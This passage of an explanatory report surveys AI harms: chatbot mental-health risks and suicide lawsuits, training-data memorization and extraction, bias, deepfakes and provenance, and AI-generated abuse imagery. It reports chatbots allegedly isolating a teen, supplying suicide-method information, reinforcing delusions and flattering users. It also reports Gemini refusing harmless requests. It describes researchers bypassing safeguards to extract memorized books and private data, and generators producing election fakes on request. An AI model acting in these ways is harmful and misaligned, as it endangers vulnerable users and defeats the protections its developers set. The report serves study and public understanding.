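| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows should not be added together. The first row is especially uncertain because the condition is so rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people. The system also misses some real cases.

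The figures show how many people depend on the quality of ChatGPT's answers, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and some of them would mention them to any confidant.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to GPT-5 that October. On difficult test conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27% to 92%, and on suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new mental health test used cases that existing models handled badly, which partly accounts for the low starting scores. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

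### Emotional dependence

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users mourned the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. In a four-week trial with 981 people earlier that year, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

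Chalkidis and Søgaard found that little AI research deals with dependence. They propose that chatbots encourage people to disengage, but see no commercial reason for companies to do this voluntarily, and argue for regulation. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and trains its models to point users who become attached to them towards other people.

### The suicide lawsuits

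Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November. It argued that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

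Both accounts of the chats could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer in between. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, some over suicides and others over delusions. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. By early 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable in any of these cases.

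The cases against Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, began earlier. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following a long attachment to one of its characters. The company argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlements left open whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's suicide.

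### Rules for minors and companion chatbots

Companies made their largest changes after these lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which can alert parents if the system detects signs of acute distress. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. How well such a ban works depends on how accurately the company can determine users' ages, and teenagers can move to another service.

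California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from that user. They must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. New York has a similar law on suicide procedures and reminders.

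The procedures for suicidal users address the most urgent danger. The reminders may help less, because in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adults who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less but were just as influenced by its flattery. Those experiments concerned disputes between people, and nobody has shown whether the result holds for a teenager attached to a fictional character.

### Evidence that chatbots help

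For some distressed people, a chatbot is better than the alternative, which may be no help at all. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among Therabot users with depression had fallen by about half on average, more than among those on the waiting list. But clinical experts had helped write Therabot's training conversations, and staff monitored the chats for safety, so the result does not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

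Evidence on ordinary companion apps is weaker. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people the app had harmed may have stopped using it before the survey. Still, a ban on emotional conversations would cut off some users who feel that a chatbot kept them alive.

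## Private data, copied works and stereotypes from the training data

A model can store some passages and pictures from its training data almost exactly, including a person's phone number or most of a novel. It also learns patterns that recur across millions of pages, such as how rarely photographs captioned "judge" show women.

### How a model memorizes a passage

Most sentences in the training text appear only once, so a model predicts them best by learning general patterns. But a famous poem or a software licence may appear on thousands of pages, and learning its exact wording reduces the training penalty each time it appears. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe the result, known as memorization, as an imprint on the model's parameters strong enough for the model to reproduce the text. At each step, the model gives the poem's next word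 a far higher probability than any alternative, though it contains no separate file of the poem.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that language models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, the text is duplicated more often, or the prompt is longer. Duplicates also make image generators more likely to reproduce training pictures. If the same photograph appears hundreds of times with the same caption, the network's best estimate of the noise to remove is one that leads back to that photograph.

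To measure memorization, researchers usually give a model 50 tokens from a known training document and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). A match this long is very unlikely to happen by chance. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.25, it would get all 50 right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At 0.99 per token, it would succeed about 60% of the time. A failure is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text, because another prompt might still produce it.

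### The 2023 studies

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used $200 worth of queries to recover more than 10,000 different passages of training text from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The passages included paragraphs from novels, computer code and a person's email signature with contact details. Of the outputs the researchers checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized details such as phone numbers and addresses.

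The researchers got that rate with an unusual prompt that made the chatbot abandon its normal style, so it doesn't apply to everyday conversations. With simpler prompts, copied passages made up only 0.02% of the output. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already reproduced, and it completed just 3.5% of them. A related model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. Chatbot training had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it, so a standard privacy test would have made ChatGPT look safe.

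Image generators memorized much less. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set. The model reproduced 94 of the images by a strict measure of similarity, and inspection by eye raised the reported total to 109. Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person.

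Google's larger generator, Imagen, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images tested. It is unfair to Imagen to compare this far higher rate directly, because the test used the 1,000 most duplicated images. A second test, using images unlike the rest of the training set, is more informative about private photographs, which may appear on the web only once. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 such images, all three of which appeared only once in the training set, and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Stable Diffusion was trained on data from LAION, a public collection that included mistakenly released medical photographs of patients and, as a later investigation found, images of child sexual abuse.

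### Whole books

Some newer models have memorized entire books. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given a short piece of the opening. The same procedure failed with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. A likely reason is that the web contains many more copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*. For some books, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found about ten times as much memorization in Llama 3 models as its worst-case estimate.

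Commercial chatbots have safeguards against copying, but these did not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. The table shows their best result for the same *Harry Potter* book:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Researchers first had to bypass safeguards | Cost of generating the text |
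|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

These figures are conservative because they count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The procedure also failed, as it should have, on a novel published after the models were trained. But the table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each.

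*Harry Potter* is not typical either. The study covered 11 books still in copyright, mostly chosen because Llama had memorized them, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. The results are also a poor guide to current chatbots, because all four models now have successors. Larger models tend to memorize more, but removing duplicates from the training data and blocking copied output both reduce copying.

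A higher estimate now looks doubtful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a book after further training on other books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the study counted matches as short as five words and combined them across 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases without having memorized them.

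Cooper helped develop the rival measurements, but the study's data support the objection. In 24 of its 243 results, the study reported that a model had memorized 20% to 51% of a book, although no output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real memorization. The researchers could have found out how much of the rest is chance by repeating the procedure on books published after the models' training.

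### Italy's case against OpenAI

A fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The leak came from user accounts, but the Garante also questioned OpenAI's right to train on personal data. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and a form people could use to object to training on their data.

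In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users.

OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally takes the lead. OpenAI had no such base when Italy began its investigation, but later set one up in Ireland. The court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction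 and did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

### Deleting a person from a model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. A company can delete a row from a database, but Lemley and Cooper explain that even a model's developers typically don't know which information it retains or where. It may also be unclear whether the model holds personal data in the legal sense. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant. A developer may find that hard to prove, because studies have shown that models can memorize their training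 data.

Retraining the model without the person's data is the surest remedy, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the existing model instead, though the information may remain in it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models still retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning. Ordinary compression, used to make the models smaller, raised that figure to 83%.

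Companies can also block names in a chatbot's output. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its reply when it was about to write certain names, including Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. Filters like this protect people from the public chatbot, but they also affect anyone else with the same name and leave the model unchanged. They can't protect anyone from an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the filter.

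### Does a model contain a copy?

Memorization also matters in copyright law. If the law treats a model as containing a copy of a book, then making or downloading the model counts as copying the book, even if nobody ever asks for the text. Courts in Germany and Britain have reached different conclusions. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, and OpenAI appealed. The same month, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of photographs from the agency Getty Images.

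The Munich court went further in July 2026 in a case against Suno, a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court treated memorization in the model as reproduction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered form. The Munich and London courts may disagree partly because of the evidence. The Munich court knew that lyrics had come out of ChatGPT, whereas researchers had extracted only about a hundred images from Stable Diffusion.

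American courts have yet to decide the question. Two federal judges ruled in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying. Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued had not presented compelling evidence in either case that the models could reproduce their works. Stronger evidence of memorization could matter in later cases.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if a user can extract the work without much difficulty. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these disputes. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*, whose author was the lead plaintiff against Meta. The same model could be lawful with respect to one book but not another, and its developer might not know which until somebody tested it.

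### How image generators exaggerate a skew

Removing duplicates does little about stereotypes, because a model learns them from many different examples. In 2023 Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg asked Stable Diffusion for hundreds of pictures of people in each of 14 jobs. Women made up 3% of the judges in its pictures, compared with about 34% of American judges. About 70% of its fast-food workers had darker skin, although about 70% of American fast-food workers are white.

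Captions can make a moderate skew in the training data larger. Suppose that 34 of every 100 training pictures of judges show women, and that half of those 34 have captions such as "female judge", while captions for men just say "judge". Women then appear in only 17 of the 83 pictures captioned "judge", or about 20%.

The generator can widen the gap further when it exaggerates a description's effect on the picture to make the two match. In a simplified model where pictures in general show men and women equally often, tripling that effect cubes the odds. Odds of 66 to 17 in favour of a man become about 58 to 1, so fewer than 2% of the generated judges are women. Real generators follow this model only roughly.

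Captions seem to affect measurements of gender bias in image generators. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated the gender skew of its training pictures, but much of the exaggeration disappeared when they accounted for differences between the captions, which often mentioned gender, and the test prompts, which did not.

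The comparison with American employment figures is also debatable, because people use the product worldwide and a developer might reasonably aim for an equal split instead. Skin tone is an imperfect match for the racial categories in official statistics, and lighting can change how dark a face looks. These problems make the fast-food result less certain, but they can't explain a gap as large as the one for judges.

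### Gemini's images of people

Google tried to correct this kind of skew when it let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people, and America's founding fathers as people of several races. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Variety makes sense for "a doctor", because the user hasn't said which doctor and real doctors vary, but not for a historical group whose members were nearly all white. Google also said the model had become too cautious and was refusing some harmless requests. That August, Google began to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people, using a newer generator and starting with paying users.

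Standard bias tests can miss a model's failure to recognise when a difference between groups matters, for example in law or history, if they reward it for treating all groups alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test ten models for this failure. They found that common methods of reducing bias could make it worse.

### Bias in newer models

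Newer generators still produce stereotypes. In March 2025, *Wired* examined hundreds of clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora and found that the pilots, chief executives and professors were men, while the flight attendants, receptionists and childcare workers were women.

Chatbots rarely state such stereotypes outright, so researchers have looked for them indirectly. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that appeared unbiased when asked directly. The models often followed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when they had to match words with social groups or choose between people for a role. The choices between people are more worrying, because a word association may only reflect knowledge that a stereotype exists.

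Studies differ on which groups the models favour in hiring. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that ChatGPT described women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote CVs, and gave its highest ratings to older men. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several leading models screen CVs, with realistic details about the employer in the prompt. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

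Both results can be right because the tasks were different. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT make up a person's history from little more than a name, so it could fill the gaps with assumptions. Karvonen and Marks supplied the history, and post-training against discrimination may have overcorrected the resulting judgments. They also found that simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, failed once the prompt included realistic details. A company that wants to use a chatbot for hiring would therefore learn more from testing it with the company's own job advertisements than from a general bias score.

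Most bias tests also use only one question per conversation, so they would miss the stereotypes that models in Tang and colleagues' test endorsed only after being pressed over many turns.

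## Realistic fake images and video

AI-generated images in 2022 often had obvious flaws, such as six-fingered hands and gibberish on shop signs. By July 2026 such flaws had largely disappeared, according to an expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* Anyone can now make a photograph or video of an event that never happened, and most viewers will struggle to tell it is fake.

### What changed after 2022

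Still images improved before video. In March 2023, a Midjourney image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled many people. Raw Story's *Rise of AI images is 'reducing trust' in what we see online* mentions it alongside fake mugshots of Donald Trump.

Generators then became good at editing real photographs. The software can replace one region of a photo with noise and remove that noise step by step while keeping the rest fixed. The network uses the surrounding pixels to fill in the region, so added smoke or a broken window matches the light around it. Most of the picture is still genuine, including the landmarks a fact-checker would use to confirm the location.

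In 2022, image generators could usually depict a president by name but not a private person, who appeared in too few of their training pictures. Many current tools need only one uploaded photo of a person to depict them, which has made sexual fakes of private people easier to produce.

Video generators remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, which keeps a face consistent throughout. Google's Veo 3 added matching speech and sound effects in May 2025. Later that year, Google charged developers about 4 cents for an image and 40 cents for a second of Veo 3 video, so an eight-second clip, which took minutes to make, cost around $3.

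The companies' safeguards stop only some political fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular tools between February and August 2026, and that every one produced convincing false content. The fakes included a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When asked for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, the video company Runway's tool replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but Gemini put them back on request.

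*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the tests on six image generators in October and found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, drew cartoons instead. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

### How well people can tell

American adults recognise pictures from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Das). In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people who sorted real photographs and Midjourney pictures were also right 54% of the time, but Pavão had picked difficult images. In a 2025 Microsoft study, about 12,500 people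 were right 62% of the time on images from several generators.

The share of fakes that people catch means little without the share of real photographs they wrongly call fake. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) measured both:

| Type of scene | AI images called fake | Real photographs called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 58% | 20% |
| Other scenes | 40% | 21% |

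The participants called AI images fake more often than real ones. Someone guessing would have called both fake equally often, so the participants could tell them apart to some extent. Their main mistake was believing that AI images were real. Practice raised the share of AI images they caught from 42% to 56% without making them more suspicious of real ones.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) notes that earlier training in visual clues helped people spot deepfakes (synthetic media showing real people doing or saying things they did not) but did not help them recognise real images. The paper's own half-hour course, which used examples of both, improved American intelligence analysts' ability to tell the two apart. But they took the course in 2024, and newer generators may no longer leave the patterns the analysts learned to spot.

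Most of these experiments show one picture without its source. Outside the laboratory, a viewer can ask who first posted a picture and whether anyone else photographed the same event. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious images together, and suggests that groups may spot fakes better than individuals.

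### Fakes in the news

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with the claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. Several accounts with paid check marks shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed, and the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim. The S&P 500, an index of American shares, dropped by about 0.3% within minutes and recovered after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. Nobody has publicly identified the picture's maker. The picture was crude, and the building did not look much like the Pentagon, so the accounts' apparent credibility probably mattered more than the quality of the image.

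Two years later, fakes of the war between Israel and Iran were far more polished. One video appeared to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport. Full Fact (2025) traced it to an Instagram post of 27 May, more than two weeks before the fighting began on 13 June, but other users presented it as showing an Iranian strike in that war. BBC Verify, the British broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that the three most popular fake videos of the war had a combined total of over 100 million views. That figure doesn't show how many people were deceived, and no one has linked the airport video to a military or political decision.

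Fake images also circulate after local events. After a stabbing in Birmingham, England, one showed masked men carrying axes at a hospital. Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* reports that someone had made or edited it with Google's AI tools, and that police said there had been no disorder at the city's hospitals. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Full Fact chooses which claims to check, so this share doesn't show how common AI fakes are online.

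### The 2024 and 2026 elections

In August 2024, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid predicted that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect that year's American election, though he did not know by how much (Farid and McIsaac, 2024, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). Others expected large numbers of deepfakes that could decide close races.

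In the best-known American case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in January 2024 in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, commissioned the audio, and the person who made it said he was paid $150. Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

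*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI's influence on the 2024 election results was overestimated. It argues that mass persuasion is difficult in any medium and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a general consensus that deceptive AI was not widespread in the general election, but warns that researchers have seen only a small part of what circulated. The evidence is good enough to reject the prediction of widespread deceptive AI, though a small effect in a close race could have gone unnoticed.

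Campaigns used AI much more in the 2026 midterms. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found over $137 million in spending on 220 AI-generated ads, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the later total and reports that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The money paid for showing the ads, so these totals measure exposure better than production costs.

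One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that most of the ads did not disclose their use of AI.

The ads do not seem to have worked well. Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, and the Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But the ads may still have won some votes for the campaigns that lost. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

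### Dismissing real footage

Realistic fakes also make it easier to dismiss real images and video as fake. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, although thousands of people had attended and many had filmed it. Researchers call the advantage a politician gains from such a denial the "liar's dividend".

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians can regain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants read about a real political scandal or watched it on video, and some then saw the politician falsely deny it. Among people who had read about the scandal, the denial won back some support and helped the politician more than staying silent or apologising. It had no clear benefit among those who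 had watched the video.

The researchers collected these data between 2020 and 2022, when most people had little reason to doubt a video. If viewers now expect any clip to be fake, a denial might work against video as well. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried about this for the midterms, but repeating the experiment would give better evidence.

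In a 2020 experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more people unsure than fooled, and those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media. This suggests that deepfakes can do harm even when they don't fool people.

### Asking a chatbot to check a picture

Many people now ask chatbots whether a picture is real. In August 2026, the charity Full Fact reported 39 major errors in five months of testing chatbots on fake content and false claims. One test used a fake picture that spread after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair plane's window. The picture does not match real photographs of the damage, according to Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane*. Most of the models called it real, though some corrected themselves when asked again days later. The 39 errors do not show how often ordinary users get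 wrong answers, because Full Fact chose material that was already misleading people.

Most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests did no better, failing to identify AI-generated pictures even when they had made them themselves. A chatbot has no memory of the pictures it has produced for other users, and its training mainly teaches it to recognise what a picture shows, which is little help when the content is plausible. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, adds that most chatbots do not look for the digital labels that could have shown the pictures were AI-generated.

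Without a label, a chatbot may rely on whatever people have written online about the picture. A viral video supposedly showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover, but the beach was apparently in Goa. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that Google's AI summary repeated the false location and even described the pebbles of Dover beach. A similar lack of reliable information online, known as a data void, could also explain why some chatbots corrected their answers about the Ryanair picture once fact-checks existed.

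During the war in June 2025, Grok called two AI-generated videos real, including the one of Ben Gurion airport, according to Euronews. X has no outside fact-checkers, so many of its users relied on Grok to verify what they saw.

### How provenance marks work

A provenance mark records where a file came from, so that nobody has to judge by eye. The main standard for signed records is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all support. It works in four steps:

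1. The generator computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes.
2. It writes a record with the hash, the name of the tool and any edits.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with a public key and computes the hash again. If both match, the record is genuine and the picture is unaltered.

The record is easy to lose, because screenshots do not copy it and many platforms remove it on upload. Most genuine photographs also never had one, so a missing record does not show whether an image is real or fake.

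An invisible watermark is in the pixels themselves, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple version, a secret key assigns each pixel a plus or a minus, and the generator makes the pixel slightly brighter or darker to match. The detector adds up how well the picture agrees with the key. With n pixels, a nudge of size d and natural variation of size s, the signal stands out from chance by

z = (d / s) · √n

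standard deviations. A nudge of only 0.5% of the natural variation gives z = 5 across a million pixels, which would almost never happen by chance. If later processing removes four fifths of the nudge, z falls to 1 and the watermark is undetectable. Google's SynthID uses trained networks instead of this formula, but it too spreads a faint signal across the whole picture.

Heavy editing or passing an image through another generator can weaken its watermark. A detector finds only the watermarks it was built for, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch its watermark off. A light AI edit can also add a watermark to a real photograph, and someone could then use the watermark to dismiss the photographed event as fake.

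Detection programs that look for statistical traces of AI need no cooperation from the generator's maker. But *What happens when AI detectors fail?* (Pal, 2026) reports that they struggle with increasingly realistic fakes. Compression can also erase the traces. False alarms are another problem. Suppose a program catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. If 2% of the pictures it checks are fake, only 28% of its alarms will be correct.

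### Labels on platforms and in law

A mark helps users only if they see it. In 2025 the publication Indicator uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to major platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. That October, the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked video from OpenAI's generator Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, in a description they had to open. Visible marks are more direct but easy to crop out. When the Brennan Center repeated its tests in October 2026, Gemini's pictures no longer had one.

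Since 1 September 2025, China has required services that generate realistic content to add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated.

The labelling duties in the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect, though an amendment gave products already on the market until 2 December. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for obvious satire and art. The disclosure duty does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, who may make many of the fakes that go viral.

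California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. It requires large providers to include provenance data in the images they generate and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find.

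## Sexual images of real people and children

A fake sexual image can humiliate the person it shows even if viewers know it is fake, so labeling it as AI-generated does little for the victim. The problem has three sources: child abuse images in scraped training data, open-weight generators that people alter to produce sexual content, and mainstream products that edit photographs of real people on request.

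### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion captioned pictures on the web, was used to train Stable Diffusion and several other image generators. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023), the study found more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside experts later confirmed over 1,000.

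Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers checked the images without looking at them, mainly by using software that computes a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with databases of known abuse images. This method misses any image that child protection groups have not yet seen, so the dataset probably contained more abuse images than the researchers found. Some of the matches came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

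The suspected images made up only about one in 1.8 million of the total. Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel's group still thought they had probably made generators better at producing harmful pictures, and that it was especially concerned about victims who appeared repeatedly, since generators are more likely to memorize duplicated pictures. It is hard to say how much difference the images made. A generator that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two, so removing abuse images from the training data is necessary but not enough.

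LAION, the German nonprofit behind the index, took its datasets offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. But LAION had distributed only links, so removing them did not delete the pictures many developers had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. Cleaning the index also did not change the models already trained on it.

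### Altered models and nudification apps

People who download an open-weight generator can switch off its filters and train it further on pictures that its developer left out. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, an earlier report written with the child safety nonprofit Thorn, found that people were using advances made for realistic adult content to produce abuse images of children.

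Synthetic abuse images often involve real children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that offenders often train models on images of real victims. Its analysts therefore keep finding new synthetic pictures of children whose abuse they already know about.

"Nudification" apps let people with no technical skill create fake nude images of someone by uploading a photograph. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received about 200 million visits in six months. If a court closes a website, its operators may still have the model and can open another.

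### How much AI-made abuse material exists

The IWF's figures are the most useful because trained analysts assess each item. The figures cover realistic AI-generated images and videos that the charity found online and judged illegal under British law.

| Period | AI-generated images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | not included in the count |

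The figures for 2025 come from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and its data page. The total of 8,029 was 14% higher than the year before, which implies about 7,000 images in 2024. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the latest count and describes it as 40% more than in the whole of 2025. (The charity now puts the 2025 figure at 4,512, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.)

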